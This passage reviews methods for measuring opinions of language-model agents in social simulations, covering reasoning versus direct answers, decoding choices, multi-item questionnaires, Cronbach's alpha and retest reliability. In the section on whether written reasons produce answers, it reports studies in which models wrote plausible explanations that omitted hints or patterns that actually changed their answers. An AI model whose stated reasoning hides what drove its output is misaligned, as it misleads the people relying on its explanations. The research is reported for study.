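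Reasoning did somewhat better at reproducing the answers of groups. On the same survey, again with the Llama model, the estimated distance between simulated and real answer distributions within groups such as women or people in their thirties was 0.082 with direct choice and 0.060 with reasoning. Asking the model to state a probability for every answer, without reasoning, did better still, at 0.054. A researcher who wants the spread of a group's opinions may therefore not need the model to write out its reasoning for each person, which took far more computing time.

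### One text or many

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested whether the value of reasoning depends on how the program picks tokens. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey without a persona. The direct prompt asked for a number "and nothing else", while the other asked for a step-by-step justification first. Each model answered the questionnaire many times with sampling at temperature 0.7 and once with greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0).

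The error is the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the average US answers, after putting every question on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results in English:

| Model | Direct, sampled | Reasons, sampled | Direct, greedy | Reasons, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
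| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.082 | 0.199 |

With sampling, reasoning brought three of the models closer to the US averages and moved EuroLLM farther from them. With greedy decoding, it doubled Mistral's error and more than doubled Qwen's. Mistral's typical error, which is the square root of its error converted to the scale from -2 to +2, was about 0.6 points with sampled reasoning and 1.7 points with greedy reasoning. For comparison, the unconverted error is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.046 between the United States and Iran.

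The formula for reasoning suggests why greedy decoding is risky. Sampling covers many texts in proportion to their probability, but greedy decoding produces only one. That text may be atypical even though each token was the most likely at its step, and any peculiarity in it affects the number. Libovický also asked all 143 questions in one conversation, so an odd justification near the start could influence many later answers. However, part of sampling's advantage may come from averaging, since the mean of many runs can match a human mean of 2.6, while a single greedy answer has to be a whole number.

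The effect of reasoning varied even within one model. With greedy decoding, reasoning lowered EuroLLM's error in English but raised it from 0.284 to 0.369 in German, measured against the same US averages. All four models are small and old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. But they do show that a study of reasoning that uses greedy decoding can reach the opposite conclusion from one that samples.

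Libovický recommends reasoning with sampling, partly because the comparison with human data stabilized after fewer samples than with direct answers. This is consistent with the larger variance in *Personas Are Not People*, because Libovický's result concerns an error averaged over a whole questionnaire, while that variance concerns repeated ratings in a single situation.

### Closeness to people is not reliability

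A method can reproduce human averages and still give unreliable scores. Suppose ten agents ignore their personas and each draws a random answer from the distribution of US answers. Over many runs, their mean will match the US mean. But all ten have the same true score T, because each would have the same average over endless repetitions. The variance of T is therefore zero, and so is reliability. The recorded differences between agents are due to chance, and a researcher who followed one agent through a simulation would mistake random variation for changes of opinion.

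Libovický's errors and the accuracy figures in *SocioBench* measure agreement with people, so they cannot establish that a reasoned answer is more reliable.

Ahnert and colleagues provide some evidence on reliability as well. They listed the answers in four ways, either as full text or with letters, and in the original or the reversed order. They then measured agreement between the predictions for the same person with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers:

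| Model size | Direct choice | Reasons, then choice | Free text, then classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 32 to 70 billion | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Reasoning inside the fixed format made answers slightly less stable, while writing free text that was classified later made them slightly more stable. The free-text method is the closest to the 2023 simulation. Its result is encouraging for that design because the models wrote a new text for each version of the list, so the 0.76 reflects differences between texts as well as in scoring. Still, the advantage over direct choice was only 0.02, and three of the four surveys were about votes. The people's descriptions also never changed, whereas an agent in a simulation has to give a stable answer while its memory grows.

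The lower agreement with reasoning may come from random sampling rather than greater sensitivity to the list of answers. If the model samples a different reasoning text each time, its answers can differ even when the list stays the same. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing agreement between versions of the list with agreement between repeated runs of one version.

### Whether the written reasons produce the answer

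Reasons that come before a rating can influence it, but they don't have to. Ruth's model might answer -1 whatever reasons it writes first, in which case p(y|r,x) would be the same for every r.

Turpin and colleagues showed a related problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option (A). On new questions, the models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason, adding hints to the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, though both models are now several generations old.

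Such omissions are harder to notice when the answer is an opinion. A wrong answer in arithmetic prompts someone to look for the flaw in the model's reasoning, but a sensible argument about vehicle subsidies can lead to +1 or to -1. If reversing the list of answers moved an agent from one to the other, the agent could write good reasons both times. The experimental method still works because it needs no correct answer. Researchers can change something irrelevant, see whether the opinion changes, and check whether the reasons mention what they changed.

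A more direct test would move the reasons from one run to another. The researcher would save a text in which Ruth dwells on the photographs, paste it into the context of a run in which she dwelt on the signals, and ask for the rating. If the rating changes to match the pasted text, the reasons affect the rating.

In the 2023 simulation, this test would always succeed, because the classifier is given only the reasons. Those reasons could have come from the tweet, the persona, the wording of the question or the model's own leanings.

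Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer. Models wrote their reasoning, then predicted how a demographic group, such as liberals, would most often answer a survey question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then given the question and the reasoning, but not the group or the answer, and had to work out which answer the model had chosen. It identified 95.7 percent of GPT-4.1's answers and 79.1 percent of Llama 3 8B's.

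This is similar to what a classifier does when it reads an agent's report without seeing the persona. For the smaller model, about one answer in five would have been different if a classifier, instead of the model itself, had chosen the answer based on the model's reasons. The figure for GPT-4.1 suggests that the choice between self-rating and classification matters less for stronger models, at least when the answer is one of a few distinct options rather than a point on a scale.

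The test cannot show that the reasons caused the answer, since a justification invented afterwards would easily pass it. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini, some of which justified an answer that GPT-4.1 Mini had already been given. The trained model's answers were recoverable in 94.6 percent of cases. Another version, rewarded only for correct answers, predicted the groups' opinions better (72.3 percent against 65.8), but its answers were recoverable in only 70.3 percent of cases.

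Part of the reason is that the rewarded version tended to consider several sides. On a second set of questions, about moral dilemmas, Zhang and colleagues read 20 of its texts from which Claude had inferred a different answer, and all of them contained reservations or competing views. Such texts are also a problem for classifiers in opinion simulations. A report that weighs both sides may be harder to score than one that repeats a slogan, and an instruction to reason step by step encourages agents to weigh both sides.

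Reasons can also be coherent but wrong for the person. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compared reasons taken from people's own explanations of how they judged a concept with reasons that language models wrote for the same people. The same statistical model was used to predict people's responses from each set. The human reasons gave the best predictions, and the generated ones often made predictions worse. The language models commonly repeated the selling points in the material they had just read, even for people who rejected those points. Several reports in the 2023 simulation began by retelling the last tweet and may have the same fault.

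An agent's actions alone cannot show why it acted, because different reasons can lead to the same action. *What People Almost Did* (2026) therefore treats an agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis about the process behind its action, and proposes checking that the situation, reasoning and action fit together. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) rejects the assumption that plausible language implies plausible reasoning, and calls for agents whose beliefs form an explicit structure that researchers can inspect and revise. Researchers could then trace a change of opinion to a particular belief, but they would have to show that this structure, rather than the language model's general tendencies, determines what the agent writes.

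### People who analyse their reasons

Asking people for reasons can also change the attitudes they report. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before giving their ratings. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In other experiments, Wilson and colleagues found that attitudes reported after people analysed their reasons could predict behaviour less well.

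Their explanation is that people do not fully know what causes their feelings. When asked for reasons, people list those that come to mind easily and are simple to put into words, then adjust their attitude to fit the list. The effect tends to be weaker for people who know the subject well.

An agent's reasons may have a similar slant, because the easiest reasons to write often come from what is already in the context, such as the last tweet or a label from the persona. But the students presumably had a reaction to the jam before anyone asked them to explain it, and the analysis disturbed that reaction. An agent that writes its reasons first may have no earlier opinion to disturb, apart from the probabilities it would have assigned to the possible answers if asked to answer directly.

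The human findings also mean that adding reasoning does not always make a simulation more realistic. A simulation of people who glance at a post and react may be more realistic without it, while a simulation of a citizens' assembly may need it. When researchers compare agents with survey participants, both should answer in the same way. In *DEBATE*, only the human participants justified their final ratings in writing, which could explain some of the difference between people and agents in that study.

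### Reasoning inside a simulation

No published study appears to have compared simulations of opinion change with and without reasoning while keeping everything else the same. The surveys above measure single answers from models that don't interact with other agents. In a simulation, reasoning could also change how strongly agents influence one another, and this effect would grow with each step.

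The closest evidence comes from tasks with correct answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models shown a majority's wrong answer went along with it in 13.3 percent of cases when they answered at once and in 6.7 percent when they reasoned first. Reasoning also reduced the effect of group identity. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, conformity rose from 13.3 to 16.7 percent without reasoning, while the rise from 6.7 to 8.1 percent with reasoning was not statistically significant.

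If reasoning also halved social influence in an opinion simulation, the agents' final opinions would be much further apart. Suppose two agents each move 10 percent of the way towards the other in every round. After five rounds, 33 percent of the original gap between them is left. If they move only 5 percent of the way, 59 percent is left. A researcher might attribute the larger spread to the personas or the topic.

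However, this result probably does not carry over to opinion questions. Reasoning also made the models better at solving the tasks, and a model that can work out the answer has less need to rely on the majority's. An agent deciding whether it likes vehicle subsidies has no correct answer to work out. Reasoning might even increase its conformity by letting it elaborate on the argument it has just read.

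*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), a study of simulated negotiations, gives another reason to test whole simulations. The range of outcomes collapsed even without reasoning. Adding reasoning did not fix this but made the simulation look better, because the usual measures of diversity did not detect the collapse. In an opinion simulation, too, varied reasons could make a group seem varied even when the recorded opinions all end up the same.

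Two experiments together would separate the effect of reasoning on the measurement from its effect on the rest of the simulation. In the first, the program would put the same side query to an agent twice from an identical context, once with reasoning and once without, and delete both answers before continuing. Repeating this at every step would show how much reasoning changes the measurement. In the second, complete simulations would run with and without reasoning, and any reasons would stay in the agents' memory. Any difference in B or D beyond what the first experiment explains would come from the influence of those reasons on later answers and later reasons.

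## Questionnaires with several items per opinion

An agent's rating of a single statement can depend on more than its opinion. An agent asked whether subsidies for electric vehicles mainly benefit wealthier buyers may disagree because it favours subsidies, because "mainly" seems too strong, or because its language model tends to disagree with any statement. The rating is the same in all three cases, and repeating the question in the same words doesn't help to distinguish them.

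Several statements about the same opinion make it possible to separate these influences. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating of statement k can be written as

qₖ = 4 + sₖ·o + a + eₖ

Here o is the agent's opinion, and sₖ is +1 for a statement that favours subsidies and -1 for one that opposes them. The term a is the agreement bias, and eₖ is the agent's reaction to the particular wording of statement k. Before averaging, the researcher reverses the ratings of the opposing statements by subtracting them from 8. If as many statements favour subsidies as oppose them, a cancels out. The reactions to particular wordings also partly cancel. If they are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, their average over six statements has a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

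Reverse-worded statements protect against some contradictory answers. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A single question would have recorded such a model as clearly extroverted or clearly introverted, but a balanced pair puts it in the middle.

Using several statements is different from asking one question in several wordings, and *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) treats the two as complementary tests. An agent could give coherent answers to six statements and still change one answer when that statement is reworded.

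### The six statements and their score

The table paraphrases the six statements that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use and adds an invented set of ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Direction sₖ | Rating qₖ | sₖ(qₖ − 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies are the quickest realistic way to lower transport emissions | +1 | 6 | 2 |
| Subsidies mostly go to wealthier people who would have bought an electric car anyway | -1 | 3 | 1 |
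| Without government money, charging stations will come too slowly | +1 | 6 | 2 |
| The market should set the pace at which electric cars replace petrol cars | -1 | 2 | 2 |
| The health and climate benefits are worth more than the cost to taxpayers | +1 | 5 | 1 |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | -1 | 3 | 1 |

If wₖ is the weight of each statement, the score is

x = Σₖ wₖ sₖ (qₖ − 4) / (3 Σₖ wₖ)

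The published formula also cuts off values outside the range from -1 to +1, which has no effect if all weights are positive. With equal weights of 1, the denominator is 18. The last column of the table adds up to 9, so this agent scores 0.5, a moderately favourable opinion. An agent that answers 7 to everything gets three contributions of +3 and three of -3, for a score of 0.

The study uses six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In each run, one model plays all ten agents. Their one-sentence personas range from a rural mechanic who doubts that electric vehicles are practical to an enthusiastic early adopter, and their starting opinions are spaced evenly from -0.8 to +0.8. A run usually lasts 20 rounds, each ending with the questionnaire. In the main condition, all agents hear one another. Over five runs, each model completes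 about 1,000 questionnaires.

The researchers also had the agents discuss a four-day working week, using six new statements. Ranking the models by the final spread of opinions gave a similar order on both topics (rank correlation 0.83). Peculiarities of the electric-vehicle statements are therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences between models, although six models are too few for a strong comparison of rankings.

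### What the reported figures mean

The usual measure of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha. For k items, after reversing the opposing ones, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σₖ var(qₖ) / var(Σₖ qₖ))

If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is 0. If every item gives the same result, alpha is 1. When the items have equal variances, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation r̄:

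α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report alphas from 0.88 to 0.97. For six items, this corresponds to average correlations between items of about 0.55 to 0.84. An agent that favours subsidies in its answer to one item therefore usually favours them in its other answers too. Random or unrelated answers would not produce this pattern.

The combined ratings of the favourable and the opposed statements correlate at -0.83 to -0.95. If agents differed mainly in how readily they agree with things, the two would rise and fall together and the correlation would be positive. Without the wording-specific reactions, it would be

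r = (var(a) − var(o)) / (var(a) + var(o))

A correlation of -0.83 means that the variance of agreement bias is at most about 9 percent of the variance of opinion. But adding a point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, so it can't be used to detect a bias that all agents share. That bias would shift the average of the six ratings before reversal, which should be close to 4 without it.

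This correlation may also add little information beyond alpha. Under the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.83 to 0.95 in absolute value between two halves of a questionnaire implies a reliability of 0.91 to 0.97 for the whole, which is almost the same range as alpha.

In 1 to 1.5 percent of questionnaires, an agent gave the same answer to all six statements. Survey researchers call this straight-lining and often take it as a sign of carelessness. An agent that answers seven every time contradicts itself, but some cases may be legitimate, since a neutral agent should answer four to every statement.

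The reported figures combine all rounds of discussion, but reliability falls as agents converge. If alpha is 0.95 at the start, the measurement error is small relative to the scores' standard deviation of 0.47. With the same error, reliability would be 0.57 at the Claude Opus 5 agents' average final standard deviation of 0.16, and 0.23 at the GPT-5.6 Sol agents' average of 0.12. Researchers who compare agents at the end of a run therefore need the alpha for the final round.

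### Whether later answers follow earlier ones

Alpha measures reliability only if the errors in the six answers are independent. A model that writes all six ratings in one reply has its first rating in context when it writes the second, and may continue in the same direction. Lin argues that if a superficial feature of the prompt determined the first answer, the consistency of the later ones comes from the conversation and isn't evidence of an underlying attitude.

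Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues do not state whether all six statements appear in the same prompt. They report that their program could read the ratings from every survey, which suggests, but does not prove, that the model answered each questionnaire in a single reply.

Libovický's survey experiment shows how strong this effect can be, because each model answered all 143 questions in one conversation. All runs of a given setup started from the same prompt, without a persona, and differed only through random sampling. If the model had answered each question in a separate conversation, its answers to different questions would have correlated across runs only by chance. Any correlation beyond chance must therefore have come from earlier text in the conversation.

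To compare these correlations with those in human data, Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance. The first step is to correlate the answers to every pair of questions, across runs for a model and across participants for a country. This gives two tables of correlations, A and B, and the distance between them is

distance = √(Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²)

Applying the same formula to a single table, without subtracting another, gives its norm, which is higher when answers are more closely related. (The published values must be on a reduced scale, since the plain norm for 143 questions would be at least 12. They are useful only for comparison with one another.)

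Mistral 7B with sampled reasoning came closest to the average US answers, but its norm was 2.80, compared with about 1.66 for people. Its self-correlation distance from the US participants was 1.62, while the distances between the human populations in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, with the largest between the United States and Iran. Mistral could thus match the average US answers even though the correlations between its answers were further from the US pattern than those of the Iranian participants.

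Part of this distance may be noise, because with 100 runs a single correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.1, compared with 0.03 or less in national samples of at least 1,200 people. But noise probably doesn't explain the high norm, because Llama 3 had a norm of only 0.90 when it answered without reasoning.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, compared the alphas of simulated and human answers. They trained two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on answers from the European Social Survey and an international survey of teachers. One version saw only a person's background and a single question. Another also saw its own earlier answers for that person. The first version's alphas differed from the human ones by 0.36 to 0.83 on average, depending on the model and test, and the second's by 0.08 to 0.13. An error of 0.83 must mean the answers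 to different items were almost unrelated.

Seeing earlier answers therefore made the simulated people more realistic, so a shared prompt is not a mistake in itself. But the consistency arose while the model was filling in the questionnaire, so it is not evidence of an opinion that existed beforehand.

The agents in the electric-vehicle study receive more information than a demographic background. Their personas indicate a stance, and the program shows them their own recent opinions. Even answers given separately might agree well under these conditions.

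*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026), a psychometric audit, supports this possibility. It compared language models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and about changes in their organisations. Each model played the same 100 employees, based on eleven profile fields such as age, position and sector. The 47 generative models wrote all 68 ratings in one text. Another 14, known as decision models, returned a separate set of answer probabilities for each question instead of text.

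GPT-6 Luna was available in both forms. Its median alpha across the 12 subscales, each a group of questions about one aspect of work, was 0.77 when it wrote all the answers in one text and 0.66 when it returned separate probabilities. The two versions also differed in profile language and sampling, so the shared text may not have caused the difference. But 0.66 is still far above zero, and two other decision models reached 0.88, so a shared profile can make answers consistent even when no answer depends on the others.

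These results may differ from the near-zero alphas in the study by Huang, Li and Shao because of how the answers were chosen. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rounded each decision model's average answer, which removes random variation. When they drew answers at random from the same probabilities, every decision model matched the human pattern of correlations less well.

Splitting a questionnaire can also change the scores. In an earlier audit with the same employees, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), the researchers gave five models the questions in one call, three calls, or twelve calls with one subscale each. Compared with the single call, three calls shifted the scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations of the individual changes, depending on the model. With twelve calls, the shift was as large as 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Even with twelve calls,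 the questions of each subscale stayed together, so this experiment can't show how consistent the answers would have been if each question had been asked separately.

The electric-vehicle questionnaire still needs a test in which the program asks about each statement in a separate side query, starting from the same context, and compares the resulting alpha and scores with those from a single reply. A 20-round run with ten agents would need 1,200 survey calls instead of 200. If alpha stayed high, the six ratings would reflect something already in the context or the model, such as the persona or the agent's recent opinions, and not just the first rating in the reply.

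### Consistent answers with the wrong structure

A simulation can match people's answers to each question without matching the relationships between those answers. Huang, Li and Shao illustrate this with two yes-or-no questions. In one group, half the members answer yes to both and half answer no to both. In another, half answer yes only to the first question and half only to the second. Each question gets 50 percent yes answers in both groups, but the relationship between the answers is reversed.

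The October audit found that the generative models usually got the direction of such relationships right but made them too strong:

| Measure | All 263 employees | The 100 employees whom the models played | Median of 47 generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between questions | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Share of variance along the strongest common dimension | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Median alpha of the subscales | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
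| Similarity of factor structure to all 263 employees | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The last row compares the underlying dimensions that a factor analysis finds in the answers. The value of 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the 100 employees are also in the group of 263. Even so, 0.82 is below 0.85, the usual minimum for a fair match.

Alpha alone would make the typical model look like a better respondent than the people it imitates. An overall similarity score can also mislead, because it compares the pattern of correlations but does not penalize a model for making all of them too strong. When compared with the 100 employees, eight of the generative models scored higher than a second sample of 100 real people did on average.

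Overly strong correlations hide distinctions that people make. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 67 percent of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire, averaged over 37 models, failed a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with 33 percent for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two explanations. A model may reduce a detailed persona to one trait, such as "hardworking", or it may pick a point on the scale early in its reply and keep using it for similar statements. They ran this test only on questionnaires answered in a single call, so they could not tell whether splitting the questions across calls would help.

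The models also differed less than people in how they rated ordinary and reverse-worded questions. In the October audit, the average ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.00 points among people and by 1.20 in the median generative model. One decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 out of 5, while people gave it 1.86. It seems to have treated most negated statements as if they were positive.

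A model is less likely to make this error with the opposed statements about electric vehicles. These are separate arguments, such as that the money would do more good elsewhere, so a model can't reverse their meaning by overlooking a "not". This may help explain the strong negative correlation between the two sets.

Alpha is also a poor guide to how widely opinions vary. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), simulated answers to questionnaires about computers and mobile devices had an alpha of about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human values. But when a persona did not use something, the model tended to choose "not really" instead of "not at all", so the lowest answer almost disappeared. The variance of the total scores was only 41 to 51 percent of the human variance. Alpha hardly changed because the variances of the individual items shrank by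 a similar proportion. In a simulation of opinion change, the same fault would make D about a third too small.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, treats this combination of high correlations and low variance as a warning sign that the model may be producing stereotyped profiles whose answers rise and fall together.

The alphas of 0.88 to 0.97 for the electric-vehicle statements could be too high for the same reason. People can hold mixed views of subsidies, while a model may treat every statement as simply for or against them. The Lithuanian employees' answers to 18 questions about organisational change had an alpha of 0.92. This implies an average correlation of about 0.39 between questions, which would give six such questions an alpha of only 0.79. But the narrower topic of subsidies also raises alpha, and so does the researchers'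 choice of personas that cover the whole range of opinion. Judging how much consistency is realistic would require people's answers to the same six statements.

### Consistency within one questionnaire

A high alpha is good evidence that a score does not depend on one oddly worded statement. If half the statements favor the opinion and half oppose it, a strong negative correlation between the two halves also makes it unlikely that agents differ mainly in how readily they agree. For these purposes, six statements are clearly better than one.

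But alpha can be high even if an agent has no stable opinion. Suppose an agent effectively tosses a coin before each questionnaire, then answers all six statements as either a firm supporter or a firm opponent of subsidies. Its answers would be consistent within each questionnaire, so alpha across many questionnaires would be close to 1. Yet its score on one questionnaire would not help predict its score on the next. In the formula X = T + W + R, the coin toss belongs to W, the difference between this report and the agent's average. All six answers share W, so alpha includes it in the true score.

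## Asking the same agent again

The only way to detect an agent that effectively tosses a coin before each questionnaire is to question it again. What the new answer shows depends on what is in the agent's context by then. Suppose a program has just asked Ruth Keller, the invented librarian, about the Moon landings. It can ask her again in three ways:

- **Resampling.** The program restores the exact context of the earlier question and samples another answer. Nothing has happened in between, so any difference is measurement error.
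- **Re-asking.** The program leaves Ruth's earlier answer in her memory and repeats the question. The model can now repeat, defend or revise what it reads there.
- **Asking after discussion.** Ruth's memory now also contains tweets from other agents, so a different answer may reflect a real change of opinion.

Resampling is the only way of asking again that matches the endless repetitions imagined in classical test theory. Psychologists can't resample people, because people remember the last interview, but a program can delete an agent's memory of it.

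Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 198 hard multiple-choice science questions to GPT-4o at temperature 0. When they sent each question three times in identical form, 22.4 percent of the pairs of answers disagreed. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer and asked it to answer again, only 8.8 percent of answers changed. Asking it to "reconsider" instead nearly doubled this, to 16.7 percent. Including the earlier answer can therefore make an agent look more than twice as steady as it is. These questions had correct answers, so the rates for opinions may differ.

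### Retest reliability and averaging

Retest reliability applies the earlier definition of reliability to resampled answers:

retest reliability = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

Here σ²_b is the variance between the agents' long-run averages, and σ²_w is the variance of one agent's readings around its own average. In the formula X = T + W + R, σ²_b is the variance of T, and σ²_w is the variance of W + R.

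In this invented example, a program has resampled five agents five times each:

| Agent | Readings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | -1, -2, -1, 0, -1 | -1 |
| B | 0, -1, -1, -2, -1 | -1 |
| C | 1, -1, 0, 1, -1 | 0 |
| D | 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| E | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

Agent C's readings have a variance of 1 and each other agent's have a variance of 0.5, so the average within-agent variance, σ²_w, is 0.6. The five agents' means have a variance of 1, which includes some noise because averaging five readings only reduces the noise variance to 0.6/5, or 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a between-agent variance, σ²_b, of 0.88. The reliability of a single reading is therefore 0.88/1.48, or about 0.6, and the reliability of a five-reading average is 0.88/1, or 0.88.

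The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result. It is the second formula for alpha, with k independent readings in place of k items and the reliability of a single reading in place of the average correlation. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.6, two readings give 0.75, five give 0.88 and ten give 0.94. Groups that have converged need many more readings. In the earlier example, where convergence lowered reliability to 0.17, five readings per agent would raise it to 0.5, and about 37 would raise it to 0.88.

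Averaging can't remove a bias that all the readings share. If the wording of the question adds 0.4 to every answer in the table, all the variances stay the same and the averages still have a reliability of 0.88, but B is 0.4 too high. The typical error of an average, measured from the opinion that an unbiased question would reveal, is

typical error = √(bias² + σ²_w/k)

This is 0.87 for one reading, 0.53 for five and 0.41 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.4. A wording that affects some agents more than others can raise retest reliability, because it adds a repeatable difference between the agents.

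### A calibration experiment in an invented town

Degli Esposti published an unusually thorough retest in July 2026, using the 120 personas from the invented Italian town. Each persona went through seven conditions, and the program reset the context before each one. In two of the conditions, the persona read the same detailed plan to replace the town's water pipes. In four others, it read an announcement of "technical evaluations" with no timetable, a notice about routine monitoring, bad news about water cuts, or an invitation to a street festival. In the last, it received no message.

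In every condition, the persona first rated its trust in the municipality from 1 to 10. It then wrote three reactions spread over an imagined day and rated its trust again. It also rated how credible the municipality's communication was and how well informed it felt. A DeepSeek chat model played all the personas, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

Because of the resets, the first trust ratings in the seven conditions amount to asking the same agents the same question seven times. Any two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86 to 0.92, averaging about 0.90. If all sets are equally noisy, this correlation is the retest reliability of a single rating. It is high partly because the personas were designed to differ in trust, with a third distrusting the municipality, a third ambivalent and a third trusting it. The same noise would produce a lower correlation in a group whose members think alike.

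Degli Esposti judged the simulation by seven criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | First trust ratings correlate above 0.80 with the hidden trust levels | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Stability | First trust ratings from any two conditions correlate above 0.85 | Lowest correlation 0.858 |
| Noise | The repeated message has the same average effect both times, within 0.5 points | Differences of 0.01 to 0.12 |
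| Specificity | The festival notice has the same average effect as no message, within 0.5 points | Differences of 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Sensitivity | Average changes in trust follow the expected order of the messages | Met, apart from one swap between near-equal conditions |
| Ordering | The rank correlation with the expected order has a p-value below 0.10 | Correlations of 0.905 to 1 |
| Receipt | Messages about water change how informed personas feel, compared with no message | Smallest difference 0.26 at temperature 0.2 and 0.10 at 0.5 |

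All seven criteria count as passed, but the sensitivity and ordering results depend on a change that Degli Esposti made after seeing the data. The original plan had six conditions and ranked the "technical evaluations" message as mildly positive. That message instead lowered trust by about half a point, and the rank correlation at temperature 0.2 was only 0.60 (p = 0.136). Degli Esposti then wrote the monitoring notice as a replacement and moved the failed message lower in the expected order. Degli Esposti reports this openly, but an order adjusted to fit the results is a weak test of them. The response to bad news is more convincing, as trust fell by 1.65 to 1.68 points at all three temperatures.

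To measure noise, Degli Esposti gave the pipe plan to three of the personas 20 times at each temperature. The change in a persona's trust had a standard deviation of about 0.77 points, and lowering the temperature did not reduce it. Across all 120 personas, the difference between the two changes in trust that followed the repeated message had a standard deviation of 1.30 to 1.40. Degli Esposti concludes that roughly half of this larger figure is noise and the rest reflects real differences between personas.

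The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because the difference between two changes is √2 times as noisy as one change. Noise of 0.77 should therefore produce a spread of 1.09, which is still less than 1.30 to 1.40. Stable differences between personas can't explain the gap, because they cancel out when a persona's second change is subtracted from its first. Dividing 1.30 to 1.40 by √2 gives a noise of 0.92 to 0.99 points per change, so the typical persona was probably noisier than the three that Degli Esposti tested. If the ratings before and after the message are equally noisy, each has noise of 0.65 to 0.70 points, equivalent to about 0.3 on a scale from -2 to +2.

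Noise of this size makes small effects hard to detect. The pipe plan raised average trust by only 0.16 to 0.29 points compared with no message. Even with 120 personas, that is roughly 1.6 to 2.8 standard errors, depending on the temperature.

### When the answer stays in memory

Degli Esposti, like Brockers and colleagues, used side queries, so no rating ever entered a persona's context. This was especially important for Brockers and colleagues, who asked about both a statement and its negation after every round. If the answers had stayed in the context, an agent could have read its own agreement with a claim just before rating the opposite claim.

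Degli Esposti samples one rating, so the result includes the randomness of sampling. Brockers and colleagues record the expected value, which the average of many direct answers would approach. In both designs, the agent's own prose stays in the context. When the personas in the invented town received no message, they still wrote their three reactions, and their average trust changed by no more than 0.07 points, so the questions and the writing had little effect on the average.

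Without side queries, a measurement can alter what it measures. Suppose an agent's next answer is a compromise between its last stored answer and the opinion p that its persona suggests:

xₜ₊₁ = m·xₜ + (1 − m)·p + eₜ

Here m is the weight of the stored answer and eₜ is fresh noise. Suppose ten agents share the same p, with m at 0.8. They have no lasting differences, so their retest reliability is zero. Yet in the long run their successive answers correlate at 0.8, because each answer largely repeats the one before. Even though the agents never communicate, the noise accumulates until the variance between them is 1/(1 − m²), or about 2.8, times the variance of eₜ.

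A model can give stored text a lot of weight, even when the text names no source. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six open models factual questions, showed them their own answers and then asked again. When simply asked to double-check, the models changed 10.3 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones. When the researchers first inserted six unattributed lines asserting the same wrong answer, the figure was 66.5 percent. Attributing each line to a numbered person lowered it to 57.4 percent, and attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4 percent.

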